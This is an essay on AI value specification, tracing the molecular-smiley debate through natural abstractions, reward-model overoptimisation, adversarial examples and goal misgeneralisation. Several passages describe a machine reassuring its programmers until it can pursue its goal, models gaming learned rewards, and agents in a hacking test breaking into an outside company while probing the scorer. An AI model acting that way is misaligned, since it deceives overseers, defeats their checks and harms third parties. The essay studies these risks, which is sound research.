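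Loosemore's main argument is that the doomsday stories assume a machine that, once it reaches a conclusion, can't consider that its own reasoning went wrong. He calls this assumption the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". He thought a real superintelligence would know that many of its abstract terms have unclear boundaries, that its knowledge may need revising, that its probabilities may be off, and that it had to cut its searches short. If its programmers told it that its plan to put everyone on a dopamine drip came from a design error, it should take that seriously. The story works only if the machine replies that it doesn't care. Loosemore expected a real superintelligence to detect the contradiction in its design and modify itself to become safe.

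*Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a reply to Loosemore, accepts most of this but denies that it helps. It argues that Yudkowsky's machine doesn't have to be certain of anything. The machine can revise its beliefs in response to the protest and understand that its programmers regard its goal as a mistake, yet still pursue that goal because nobody programmed it to want what they want.

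The reply is the stronger argument in this exchange. Every item on Loosemore's list is a way of being wrong about the world, but the programmers' protest is evidence about what they wanted, not about whether the drip will produce happiness as the machine's goal defines it. The protest would be highly relevant to a machine whose goal was to do what the programmers meant, but the intended concept would then already guide its behavior, which is the point in dispute.

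Loosemore also thought his opponents were wrong to imagine a machine that reasons in explicit statements, with its goal written as one of them. He preferred systems in which a very large number of weak constraints settle together, so that no single statement can go disastrously wrong. He counted no working examples of the logical kind at a human level, but considered the roughly seven billion people alive to be examples of the other kind. Today's neural networks are closer to the kind he preferred, as nobody codes their goals explicitly. But they can still generalize from their training in unwanted ways, as GPT-4.1 did when training on economics answers changed its opinions about crime and medicine.

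### Knowing and caring

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute) had answered an earlier version of Loosemore's argument in 2013. His essay's title, *The genie knows, but doesn't care*, became the usual summary of the reply. Bensinger granted that a superintelligence would understand human wishes, possibly better than people do, but argued that its goals need not depend on that understanding.

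Bensinger objected that programmers who want a machine to do what people mean have to write that goal before any machine is clever enough to help. The system they program at the outset, which he calls the seed, is not yet a superintelligence. If their description of "do what we mean" is slightly wrong, the seed improves itself in pursuit of the wrong description. The resulting superintelligence could see the mistake but would have no reason to correct it. In a comment on *Magical Categories*, Bensinger applied this to the smiley dispute. He argued that even if a superintelligence too dumb to understand human values makes no sense, an AI could be good enough at programming to build better AIs while still understanding human values poorly.

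The argument assumes that a machine would become skilled at programming before it understood people well, or at least before people lost the ability to change its goals. This was a reasonable guess in 2013. In 2010, Yudkowsky had warmly approved a reader's remark that controlling the Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Language models reversed the expected order, since they could discuss ethics in fluent English well before they could match people in general scientific ability.

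### Natural abstractions

Bensinger granted that the machine would understand people. In the early 2020s, John Wentworth, an independent researcher, proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, which gives a reason to expect such understanding from almost any capable learner. Most details of a thing make no difference to anything far from it. A litre of gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but someone who wants to predict its effect on the rest of the room needs only a few numbers, such as temperature and pressure. A learner with limited memory benefits from keeping those summaries and discarding the rest. Wentworth conjectured that many different kinds of learner would end up with roughly the same summaries, and that these are mostly the concepts people already use.

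If he is right, the count of 2^(2^65536) possible concepts matters little for a learner that understands the world. A machine would find "grue", or a rule that accepts galaxies and one of two cats, no more natural than we do. The hypothesis therefore partly answers both Goodman's riddle and Yudkowsky's counting argument.

The natural abstraction hypothesis helps less with the molecular smiley. A smile on a living face is a natural abstraction if anything is, but so are the curved shape that faces and drawings share and the broader class of signs that people recognise as smiling. A machine that understood people well would have all three concepts, because people use them all. The concepts agree on every photograph of a smiling or frowning person but disagree on the smiley. The hypothesis rules out the absurd candidates but leaves these sensible ones, which Hibbard and Yudkowsky were arguing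 about.

What people value may also not be natural in Wentworth's sense. A commenter on *Magical Categories* contrasted human concerns, which are the product of one complicated evolutionary history, with iron, which has a simple definition because it is a common pattern in nature. The commenter added that the average chimpanzee predicts chimpanzees better than the average human does, although the human is more intelligent. However, a machine trained entirely on human writing would probably learn concepts that matter only to humans. Those concepts would then be learnable from human data without being an inevitable result of intelligence.

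### Barnett's argument

By 2023, OpenAI's language model GPT-4 answered moral questions sensibly and usually did what its users meant. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that MIRI's researchers should therefore conclude that alignment was easier than they had thought.

Readers often took Barnett to mean that MIRI had expected a superintelligence not to understand human values. He denies this in the first lines of the post and agrees that MIRI never expected it. He also doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values. His argument is about the "value identification problem" MIRI had described, which was to produce an explicit function that separates good outcomes from bad ones roughly as people would. A system that only understands values doesn't provide such a function, because it might lie or stay silent. GPT-4 came close to providing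 one, since anyone could describe an outcome to it in text and get a judgement nearly as good as an average person's, so in the terms used here, Barnett's evidence is about reporting.

Barnett cited a 2017 talk by Nate Soares, then a MIRI researcher. Soares described Mickey Mouse in *Fantasia*, who tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and ends up with a flooded room, and called this "pretty realistic" as a portrayal of AI. He said the trouble was that Mickey's instruction left out many other things Mickey cared about. Barnett doubted that near-future language models would fail that badly at such a task. He also thought it unfair to demand better judgement than an average person's, because Yudkowsky's early essays had described the problem as capturing the judgements that "you would make".

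Yudkowsky replied that Barnett had misread the structure of the argument. He said the complexity of human wishes was meant to show that what people must get into a machine's preferences is complicated, which makes an already unreliable process harder and more dangerous. It was never meant to show that a machine would have trouble predicting those wishes, so on this account GPT-4's good answers are not evidence against the argument.

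Bensinger added a reason why a system should learn to understand people more easily than to care about them. False beliefs lead to bad predictions, so training on prediction will tend to correct a bad model of people. Wrong preferences get no such correction, because a system can be excellent at astronomy or economics without valuing human welfare. A MIRI research agenda that Barnett quotes gives contraception as an example. People have learned that natural selection made sex pleasurable because it leads to reproduction, but they have not concluded that they ought to stop using contraceptives.

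Barnett's reading of the smile example has more support than Yudkowsky allowed. *Magical Categories* describes the real problem of building friendly AI as "one of communication", of "transmitting category boundaries" that no training data fully mark out. Conveying the concept is therefore a large part of the difficulty. But the post was always about conveying it into the machine's goals, so Yudkowsky is also right that answering a question correctly is not enough. The evidence from language models should lower estimates of how hard it is to convey a concept like "smile", but it does little to resolve the question of steering.

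Yudkowsky's post was also too pessimistic about what training neural networks on examples could achieve. It ridiculed the idea of building a chess player by training a network on winning and losing sequences of moves, but neural networks have since become central to game-playing programs. In tests of DeepMind's AlphaGo, a network that chose Go moves without any search won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source program at the time, which ran 100,000 simulations for each move. However, the rules of Go determine who has won, so every finished game can be used to correct the network's estimates of which moves win. A network that misclassifies smiles gets no such correction in cases that nobody has labelled.

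A year later, Barnett admitted that his careless wording had caused some of the confusion, and he put his point in terms of behaviour. He wrote that language models usually carry out instructions as the user intended, without the disastrous literalism of the old thought experiments. This is a claim about steering, and it matches most users' experience with everyday requests. The remaining disagreement is about whether this behaviour would continue in a system that was far more powerful or trained more heavily to succeed at tasks.

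### How closely the categories agree

About sixteen years after Yudkowsky's post, the AI researcher Alex Turner bet that a language model would not count a molecular smiley as what people want. He then tested this and reported that he was right.

This is a direct test of the example, but a weak one. It was a single informal question, and the model may well have read Yudkowsky's post or discussions of it, in which case the smiley was no longer a new case. Another participant objected that a system trained to produce answers that people rate highly would reject the smiley whatever its goals were. An older commenter on the post had argued that a machine that wanted smiles would gain so much from copying faces later that its main reason for behaving well early on would be to reassure its programmers, perhaps by claiming to understand what they meant. Nothing suggests that current chatbots secretly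 want smiles. The correct answer is evidence about what the model reports, and some evidence that it represents the concept, since it is hard to give good answers about a distinction one can't draw.

Psychologists test agreement more broadly by showing people three objects, such as a cat, a dog and a hammer, and asking which is the odd one out. Millions of these answers together reveal how people group things. In 2025 Changde Du and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and elsewhere gave this task to a language model and to a model that also takes images. They collected 4.7 million judgements about 1,854 everyday objects and found that 66 underlying dimensions captured the models' answers well. Many of these dimensions were easy to interpret, and the objects clustered in much the same way as they do for people. This supports Wentworth's idea that different learners arrive at similar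 concepts, but both models had learned from human material, so the study didn't test a learner independent of people.

Making image networks more capable has not reliably closed the gap between their judgments and people's. In 2023, Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues compared many networks on the odd-one-out task. They found that a network's size and architecture made almost no difference to its agreement with human answers, while its training data and objective mattered much more. This result is awkward for Hibbard's argument, because he expected better recognition to lead to agreement.

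In 2025 Muttenthaler, working with Google DeepMind and others, looked for the cause. People organise their concepts in levels, from a particular breed of dog up to animals in general, and the networks did not capture all of these levels. The researchers trained a teacher model to imitate human odd-one-out judgements, then used it to adjust several existing networks. The adjusted networks agreed with people more closely across a range of similarity tasks. They also performed better on ordinary image tasks and under distribution shift. The experiment bears directly on representation because it changed how the networks arrange images internally. The improvement came from adding information about human judgements, which is roughly what Yudkowsky said the learner lacked. This also made the networks more capable, roughly as Hibbard would have expected.

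A learner that agrees with people about everyday objects may still disagree when someone describes a familiar thing in an unfamiliar way. A 2026 essay on value generalisation, which means extending human values to situations that nobody has met before, tested this on Claude Fable 5, a recent model from Anthropic. According to an old story, Plato defined man as a featherless biped, and Diogenes answered by holding up a plucked chicken. The prompt given to the model described the chicken as a small pale fellow, whom Diogenes was gripping by the neck while arguing that the fellow was too stupid to be human. The model ruled that the fellow was clearly human. It also noticed the resemblance to the old story and suggested that Diogenes use a chicken instead.

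A reader objected that bystanders would have seen the chicken, whereas the model had only a few misleading words. That seems fair, and the description would probably mislead many people too. The example still shows a limit on reporting, because the answer depends on how accurately the question describes the case. Someone who described a molecular smiley as "a tiny smiling face that brings joy" might get a different answer from Turner's.

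The essay proposes systems that notice when a case is unfamiliar and look for the features that matter before judging it. Its author believes that today's models lack this ability and hopes to build it into a system's goals from the start, perhaps commercially. The essay reports no trial of the method. It is most useful in explaining why values are harder to extend than other concepts. A machine that only predicts the world can drop the concept "human" if another works better, but a machine meant to protect humans must keep the concept and can't learn from observation how to apply it to a new kind of case.

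### Concepts that a model has and does not use

Some experiments have shown that a model can represent a concept and still act on a different one. In the feature-strength study, naming the intended feature in the prompt usually moved the fine-tuned models towards it. So in many cases the models could already use that feature, but the labels alone had not led them to do so. These were small models sorting short texts, but the difference between having a concept and using it was easy to measure in that setting.

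How much a misplaced boundary matters depends on what people want the system to do. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that small flaws in motivation are dangerous in a system that optimises the world without limit, but that nobody has to build such a system. The aim is a system that follows instructions safely, which depends most on the motivations that make it reject options for going rogue. Such a system could be wrong about many borderline smiles without doing great harm, as long as it reliably refused to take over anything to make more smiles.

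In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked. Models that skilled could very probably have said, if asked, that their testers did not want them to attack an outside company. If so, they could state the intended limit but did not act on it. Some of the agents may instead have thought the break-in was part of the exercise, in which case they misjudged where the limit was.

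## What happens when a learned concept becomes a goal

A photo-album program that would misclassify a molecular smiley may never encounter one. But Hibbard proposed using a learned concept to reward a machine. Such a machine would be rewarded for finding anything the concept accepts, including things that nobody could have photographed.

### Sorting cases and searching for them

A photo-album program sorts the pictures people give it, whereas a machine with a goal scores each outcome it could bring about and produces the one with the highest score.

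Suppose, for illustration, that a classifier scores every case by how much it resembles a smile, and that one case in a million is a non-smile that scores higher than any real smile. Someone who uses it to sort 10,000 photographs has about a 1% chance of encountering such an error. A company that sorts a billion photographs will misfile about a thousand, which is a nuisance at worst.

Now suppose a machine draws N candidates at random from the same source and keeps the one with the highest score. It keeps an error if at least one candidate is an error, which has probability 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^N.

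| Candidates compared | Chance that the winner is an error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 10 million | 99.995% |

The classifier is the same in every row, and only the amount of searching changes.

A machine can also end up producing things wrongly classified as smiles because they take less energy to make. Suppose the classifier outputs only yes or no, so that no error can outscore a real smile, and the machine has a million units of energy. A real smile takes one unit, because the machine has to please somebody first, while a molecular smiley takes a billionth of a unit. The machine can then make a million real smiles or a quadrillion molecular ones. If its goal is only to maximize the number of smiles counted, it has no reason to make any real ones.

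Both calculations require that some of the objects the classifier mistakes for smiles score higher than real smiles or are easier to make. Otherwise, the search would pass over them. But a designer can't tell from the error rate alone whether the classifier makes errors of this kind. The designer also measured that rate on photographs, and it could be far higher among the things a machine might build out of molecules.

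### Yudkowsky's two scenarios

Yudkowsky imagines two failures. In the first, the learned concept wrongly includes molecular smileys. In the second, the concept matches Hibbard's own judgement of faces, but the machine mass-produces faces wired into smiles.

Suppose Hibbard had to label a photograph of each product before mass production started, judging only whether it showed a smile. He would say no to the molecular smiley but yes to the wired face, because Yudkowsky stipulates that the learned concept already agrees with Hibbard about faces. More labels of this kind can therefore repair the concept in the molecular scenario, but they can't prevent the wired faces.

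Smiles are uncertain evidence of happiness even when nobody is manipulating them, and they stop being evidence once a machine can produce them directly. Adding voices and body language, as Hibbard proposed, would give the machine more signals to fake.

Hibbard's complaint is fair, because he wanted a recogniser of happiness that used faces as evidence, and Yudkowsky grants him only a perfect recogniser of facial expressions. A perfect recogniser of happiness would presumably reject a wired face. But "happiness" also has cases that nobody labelled, so the problem of where the concept's boundary lies remains. Yudkowsky mentions a tiny agent with its happiness counter set to a googolplex, an enormous number. It is harder to say whether such an agent is happy than whether a molecular smiley is a smile.

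### Good behaviour while smiles are hard to get

In both scenarios, a weak machine can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it tells jokes, fixes things and does what its programmers ask. A machine that cared about its programmers would do much the same. As long as the machine has no easier way to produce smiles, both goals lead to the same actions, so observers can't tell from its behavior which goal it has.

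As a commenter on *Magical Categories* described, a machine that plans ahead also has a motive to reassure its programmers until it can make smiles itself. With invented numbers again, a thousand smiles a day for ten years come to 3.65 million, or about four billionths of the quadrillion molecular smileys in the example. Such a machine would give up the early smiles if that made its programmers trust it. A machine without foresight would be easier to catch, because it would make smiles the easy way as soon as it could.

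Yudkowsky's account makes the change look more sudden than it would probably be. Long before a machine could build anything out of molecules, it could hold a drawing of a smiley in front of its camera, pay people to grin, or tickle them. If it classified the drawing as a smile, its programmers would probably find out while they could still switch it off. They could label the drawing as a negative example, and they would learn that the concept was less reliable than they had thought. This is a good reason to expect some warning, but it is less reassuring if the machine plans ahead, or if the programmers relabel the drawing and assume that this fixes every similar case.

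### The dispute over generated faces

Yudkowsky argued that human values are fragile, meaning that leaving out one component can ruin the result. A machine with every human value except a dislike of boredom might repeat one perfect moment forever. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replies that human faces could be called fragile in the same way, because a face without a nose hardly looks like a face. Yet neural networks trained on photographs generate convincing faces with noses. She shows eight generated faces that she did not specially select, though she says she once saw one made of neon green goo.

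A person who writes down human values from memory may leave one out, such as boredom, much as a child drawing a face from memory may forget the nose. Grace thinks a network that learns from many examples instead gets everything slightly wrong, and that the error shrinks with more data. She also argues that the error doesn't have to reach zero, since people's values already differ without disaster. She says she can't describe a set of values that is very close to a human's and still catastrophic. She allows for one serious exception, a system that only pretends to have the values its trainers intended.

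Her argument carries over easily to smiles. A network trained to generate photographs of smiling people produces images of faces with teeth and cheeks, rather than smiley faces made of two dots and an arc.

Critics replied that drawing a typical face is a different task from finding the image with the highest face score. A generator imitates the range of faces in its training photographs. A machine with a goal needs a score for every possible outcome, including outcomes unlike anything in the training data, and then searches for the outcome that scores highest. One critic said he would be impressed when the highest-scoring image looked human. Similarly, someone who wants an excellent essay needs a reliable way to recognise excellence. Finding the most probable essay would not help, because it might be a single word.

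Grace's defenders answered that nobody has to use a network this way. A face generator asked for its most typical output draws an ordinary face. Many image generators combine a model of what realistic pictures look like with a second model that steers towards the request, and a machine could choose plans similarly, by favouring good plans among realistic ones. The critics granted that staying close to realistic examples helps, but thought it would sacrifice too much. Faces are common in photographs, so a face generator loses little by staying close to them, whereas the outcomes people most want from a powerful machine may be unlike anything that has happened before. People also recognise faces almost perfectly but are much worse at recognising good plans, so a plan that merely looks good could fool the people who provide the labels.

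Grace has her own reasons to doubt that machines will maximise anything. Perfect maximisation requires too much computation for any physical system, so real systems lie on a scale, with a simple thermostat near one end and a system that would build a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees towards the other. She can imagine a machine made of a huge number of reflexes that reliably tidies a house without looking for strange new ways to do it. If maximisers tend to cause disasters, or even small unpleasant surprises, customers have a reason to buy something less extreme. Short-term goals would also reduce the incentive to gather resources, since someone who only wants to win the current timed chess game has no use for more of them.

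I don't expect either side of the argument about faces to settle the smile example. Given Grace's evidence, though, a modern network probably wouldn't leave out the fact that smiles belong to people, a mistake that a programmer writing rules by hand might make. We can infer much less from that evidence about how a learned score behaves when something searches for its highest value.

### Adversarial examples

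Researchers have searched for image classifiers' errors for years and usually find them quickly. An adversarial example is an input altered so that a network misclassifies it, although it looks ordinary to people. Zack M. Davis explains in his 2024 essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* that the calculation engineers use to adjust a network's connections and reduce its error on a picture can also show how to adjust the pixels to increase that error. Changes too small for people to notice can make the network completely confident in a nonsensical answer.

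This search finds errors far more efficiently than the random draws in the table, since every step moves towards one. Davis concludes that a function that is right almost all the time on natural inputs isn't safe for guiding an enormous search over unnatural ones.

One experiment he describes shows that a classifier can pass a very large test and still make errors on other points. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to distinguish points on two spheres, one inside the other, with radii of 1 and 1.3 in a high-dimensional space. After a million training examples, the network made no mistakes on ten million new random points. But the boundary it had learned was a stretched ellipsoid, and along most of its axes it lay inside the inner sphere or outside the outer one. The network would therefore misclassify some points on the spheres, although none of them had appeared in the test.

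Ilyas and colleagues argued that many adversarial examples exploit patterns that predict the right answer but that people can't see. They trained a network only on adversarial examples, labeled with the wrong classes that the changes had induced, and it still did well on ordinary pictures. So a smile classifier might rely on some fine texture in photographs of smiling people, and a search for images it classifies as smiles might find that texture in something with no face.

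The usual defence is adversarial training, in which engineers search for such errors during training and teach the network the right answers. When Madry and colleagues did this with handwritten digits, invisible changes no longer worked well. An attacker had to make changes that a person would also notice, such as deleting part of the loop of a 9 to make a 7 or a 4. Gaziv and colleagues trained networks on photographs in a similar way and searched for larger changes, though these were still less than a quarter of the typical difference between two photographs. The changes that altered the networks' answers also altered what people reported seeing, while random changes of the same size had no effect on people.

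These results bear on an argument from 2018. Yudkowsky expected that no matter how much computing power anyone used, networks trained by gradient descent would keep "weird squiggles" in their boundaries that a powerful intelligence could find. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, guessed that a large enough network with enough data and adversarial training would probably be robust. Davis tentatively leans towards Christiano's view, though he says he is not an expert.

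The first commenter on the essay was more doubtful, for reasons that apply to the molecular smiley. Adversarial training needs a limit on what the attacker may change and a correct label for each altered case. Engineers can assume that a photograph keeps its label if only a few pixels change slightly. A superintelligence that rearranges matter has no such limit, and someone would have to label whatever it came up with. The experiment by Gaziv and colleagues also suggests that people make errors that a search could find.

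Past defences are another reason for some caution. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) examined Sabre, a published defence that supposedly made image classifiers three times more robust than the best earlier method did. Correcting a bug in the evaluation reduced Sabre's measured accuracy under attack to 0%. Its developers revised it several times, but small changes to the attack or the code, in one case a single minus sign, broke the later versions too. Researchers are still making progress. *Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision as a baby version of general AI alignment*, a 2024 post, discusses a method that classifies several blurred and noisy copies of an image at once. This makes the classifier harder to fool, and searching against it tends to produce pictures with a recognisable overall structure instead of textured noise.

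If this work succeeds completely, a machine that searches for the highest smile score will find something that people also see as a smile. That would rule out the plain molecular smiley, but it might not rule out Yudkowsky's realistic miniature face, and it certainly wouldn't rule out the wired human faces.

### Learned rewards under heavy optimisation

Reward models, the closest existing systems to Hibbard's plan, usually learn from people's choices between pairs of answers. Researchers call a reward model a proxy because its scores stand in for what people want.

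In a standard experiment published in 2023, Gao and colleagues replaced human labellers with a large "gold" reward model. They used the gold model to label the training data for a smaller proxy model, then optimised against the proxy while recording the gold score. As optimisation increased, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much labels can improve the results. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). They trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they generated 8,192 answers, used the proxy to choose the best of N, and looked for the N at which the gold score peaked. The procedure is the same as in the table of invented numbers, with answers in place of smiles.

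They also proved a limit for a simplified model in which the true values of the answers follow a bell curve. The average gain over an unselected answer is at most

σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the spread of true values, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. K measures how far optimisation has moved the choice of answers away from the original model's. For choosing the best of N answers, K is conventionally ln N − (N − 1)/N. Searching harder raises K, but once K exceeds the other term, the data determine the limit. If p is 1, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises that limit by only about 37%.

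The measured peaks grew slowly in much the same way. A curve based on the square root of the logarithm of M fitted them closely, but for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm fitted about equally well, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. The gold model is itself a learned network, so the experiment can't detect errors that it shares with the proxy. If both models wrongly gave a molecular smiley a high score, the experiment would count it as an excellent result.

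Higher proxy scores can come with much worse answers. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a language model trained to reason about legal cases. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy on 84 held-out cases fell from 50% to 33%. In a test on 320 cases after training, the model got 141 wrong that its original version had got right, and corrected only four of the original's mistakes. Its answers had also become longer, with more citations and legal jargon, which made them look more like a lawyer's work.

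An imperfect proxy doesn't always lead to this result. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every true score. Every score is wrong, but the ranking is still correct, so choosing the highest score does no harm. The same article reports that Khalaf and colleagues found the true score can also rise steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The outcome depends on whether the errors favour the things that optimisation selects, as in the example with cheap and expensive smiles.

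A proxy's accuracy on ordinary test cases is a poor guide to how well it will work as a goal. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes reward models that reason before scoring. They consistently beat simpler ones on validation tasks, but the advantage shrank and often reversed when language models were trained against them. The survey also reports that retraining a reward model on fresh human feedback slows the decline, but helps less each time. This somewhat supports Hibbard's later idea that people should keep correcting the recogniser, but suggests that correction has limits.

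### When a wrong goal becomes a catastrophe

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) distinguishes disappointing results, such as a language model writing worse legal answers, which destroys nothing, from disastrous ones. It compares a machine's results with two reference points. The first is the value of the world if nobody switches the machine on. A robot that knocks over a vase falls slightly below this value. The second is the value of a very simple course of events unrelated to what people want, such as a world in a random arrangement. The closer a machine brings the world to this second point, the more it has undone what people have built and what already suited them.

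A galaxy full of molecular smileys would be close to the lower reference point, since it would contain nothing that anyone values. It would still be better than what a machine whose goal was to make people suffer would produce, which is why the definition doesn't use the worst possible outcome as its reference.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), an earlier paper by the same researchers, examines when a machine would cause a catastrophe by choosing whatever scores best on a fixed proxy for good outcomes. A robot controlled by an untrained network will probably fall over, which is useless but harmless, but a superintelligent robot that pursues an arbitrary goal with full knowledge of its surroundings may rearrange the world. The paper proves that under certain conditions a sufficiently capable machine causes a catastrophe with almost any such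 proxy, unless its designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Random or simple behaviour is safe under the same conditions.

The proof assumes that the machine maximises a fixed score, but Grace doubts that useful machines will do this. It also assumes that most outcomes are worth almost nothing to people. That seems reasonable for arrangements of matter in general, but less so when the machine can only choose among ordinary actions.

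The same paper shows that the right limit on a machine's abilities avoids the catastrophe and produces something valuable. With the invented numbers from the start, a machine that compares a thousand candidates will usually find a very good smile, with a 0.1% risk of choosing an error, while one that compares ten million will almost certainly choose an error. To set a sensible limit, the designer would need to know roughly how common such errors are among the things the machine can make, which a test on photographs doesn't measure.

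## How the example relates to goal misgeneralisation

A machine that fills the galaxy with molecular smileys still plans and builds competently, but it pursues a goal nobody wanted. Researchers distinguish several ways a trained system can end up like this, and these need different fixes.

Suppose a delivery robot earns a reward for every parcel it leaves at the right address, and in each training street the customer's house happens to be the only one with a blue door. In a new street, the robot takes every parcel to a blue door, regardless of the address on the label. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations even though the feedback in training was correct. If the robot instead drove into a hedge and stayed there, it would have lost its competence, so this would not be goal misgeneralisation. If the company had rewarded the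 robot for every parcel it put down anywhere, and it emptied its van at the first house, the fault would be in the reward, which is called goal misspecification.

We can roughly distinguish goal misgeneralisation from a misspecified reward by checking how the robot scores on the reward it was trained on. A robot with a misspecified reward scores well, whereas the robot at the blue doors scores badly.

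### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to play it, with a reward of 10 only for reaching the coin. In every training level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still crossed the levels skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

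The agent never received a reward for reaching the end of the level without the coin. But in training the coin was always at the end, so the rewards fitted the goal of getting the coin and the goal of reaching the end equally well, much as labels fit both features in a complete spurious correlation.

The agent was not completely indifferent to the coin, because it missed the coin somewhat less often than a character that couldn't see it would have. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure.

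The agent might also have learned to head for the end wall rather than to move right. To find out, the researchers examined the two parts of the trained system, a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come and an actor that learns to choose moves the critic rates highly. The critic gave high values to positions at the end of a level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall passable. In all 114 trials in which the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept going right, although the critic rated the position just before the wall highest. So the critic had learned to value the wall and the actor had learned to move right, but neither had learned to value the coin.

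In a maze game, the same researchers always put a piece of cheese in the upper right corner during training. When they moved the cheese afterwards, the agent still went to the corner. Varying the cheese's position within a small region around the corner during training did not stop the agent from relying on the corner. It stopped only when the region was quite large.

In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in random places, so it could not rely on position. The researchers then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had generalised by colour rather than shape. This is a failure only if the designer wanted the agent to reach lines.

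In the last game, the agent earned a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test levels, which had twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures in a corner of the screen that showed the keys it already had.

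Any odd behaviour is easy to describe as the pursuit of some goal, so Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal test. They compare the probability of an agent's path if the agent is pursuing one of a list of possible goals with its probability if the agent is following a fixed routine with no goal. Goal misgeneralisation requires a low reward and a path that the goals explain better than the routine does. In a small grid, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent walking to the goal's old location was pursuing a goal. For an agent that got stuck when it started from a new place, the probability was 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

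### The wrong guide, and other cases

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines the term in a way that also applies outside reinforcement learning. (This Shah worked at DeepMind and is not the Shah who studied simplicity bias.) A system misgeneralises its goal if it could achieve the intended goal in a new setting, perhaps after a little extra tuning, but its behaviour there fits some other goal. The definition doesn't require the system to represent a goal internally or to want anything.

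Their main example is an agent that must visit coloured spheres in an order that changes from one game to the next. In training, it learned to visit them correctly by following an expert bot that already knew the order. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always used a wrong order. The agent followed this bot too and repeatedly lost reward. It could observe those losses, so it had the information it needed to stop following the bot and explore for itself.

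The researchers also turned the agent's view upside down, and it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a loss of competence. When the agent skilfully followed the wrong bot, it scored lower than it would have by doing nothing or moving at random, which would usually have earned a reward of 0 or 1.

In another of their examples, only the agent changed the environment. It earned rewards by chopping trees, which grew back more slowly when fewer were left. While it was bad at chopping, getting faster always earned it more reward, so its experience fitted both "chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably". Once it became good at chopping, it cut down nearly all the trees and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to chop sustainably. This is closer to the smile example than CoinRun is, because Yudkowsky's machine also meets new cases because its own ability grows. The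 agent eventually recovered because trees always grew back, if slowly. In versions where they could die out permanently, it drove them to extinction.

Language models can fail in this way without any further training. The researchers gave Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples in which the model asks a user for the values of two unknown letters and then calculates the answer. Gopher adapted well to problems with one or three unknowns, but when given 6 + 2, which has none, it asked "What's 6?" It did this even though the researchers had stated the intended behaviour in the prompt by telling it to give the answer once it knew all the values.

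### When two goals fit the same training

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states the common pattern precisely. The paper examines how to train an AI system to report honestly what it believes, including things its developers can't check, but part of its argument concerns goals in general.

An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and a distribution specifies which kinds of situation the agent faces and how often. Let U be the objective that training rewards, and let U′ be a different objective. A training environment is ambiguous between U and U′ if, on every training distribution, the policies that are best for U are exactly those that are best for U′. The two objectives diverge substantially if, on some distribution, every policy that is best for U′ performs very badly on U.

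Friedl and colleagues prove a lemma about environments of this kind. It assumes that

- the training environment is ambiguous between U and U′;
- the two objectives diverge substantially on some distribution outside training;
- the training method may produce any agent that performs optimally on the training distributions.

Under these assumptions, training may produce an agent that pursues U′ outside the training distribution. Because of the ambiguity, an agent that acts optimally for U′ on every distribution is also optimal for U throughout training, so the method may produce it. On the distribution where the objectives diverge, this agent still competently pursues U′ and does very badly on U.

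The lemma shows only that training may produce the bad agent, not how likely this is. The third assumption also leaves out inductive bias, which makes real training methods favour some agents over others. However, Friedl and colleagues count a method as indifferent between two agents if, as far as the developers know, it could produce either. The result therefore applies to anyone who can't rule out the bad agent, even if their method would never produce it. As with the no-free-lunch theorems, correct feedback alone doesn't guarantee a good agent, but sensible training may still work most of the time.

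Goal misgeneralisation can also occur when the training data does not fit the intended and unintended goals equally well, because an agent can learn a goal that is only good enough in training. In the game with keys and chests, an agent that pursued only keys would not have been optimal even in training, since it would have had no reason to open a chest. In some of the training mazes, the cheese was often outside the corner, yet the agent kept going to the corner.

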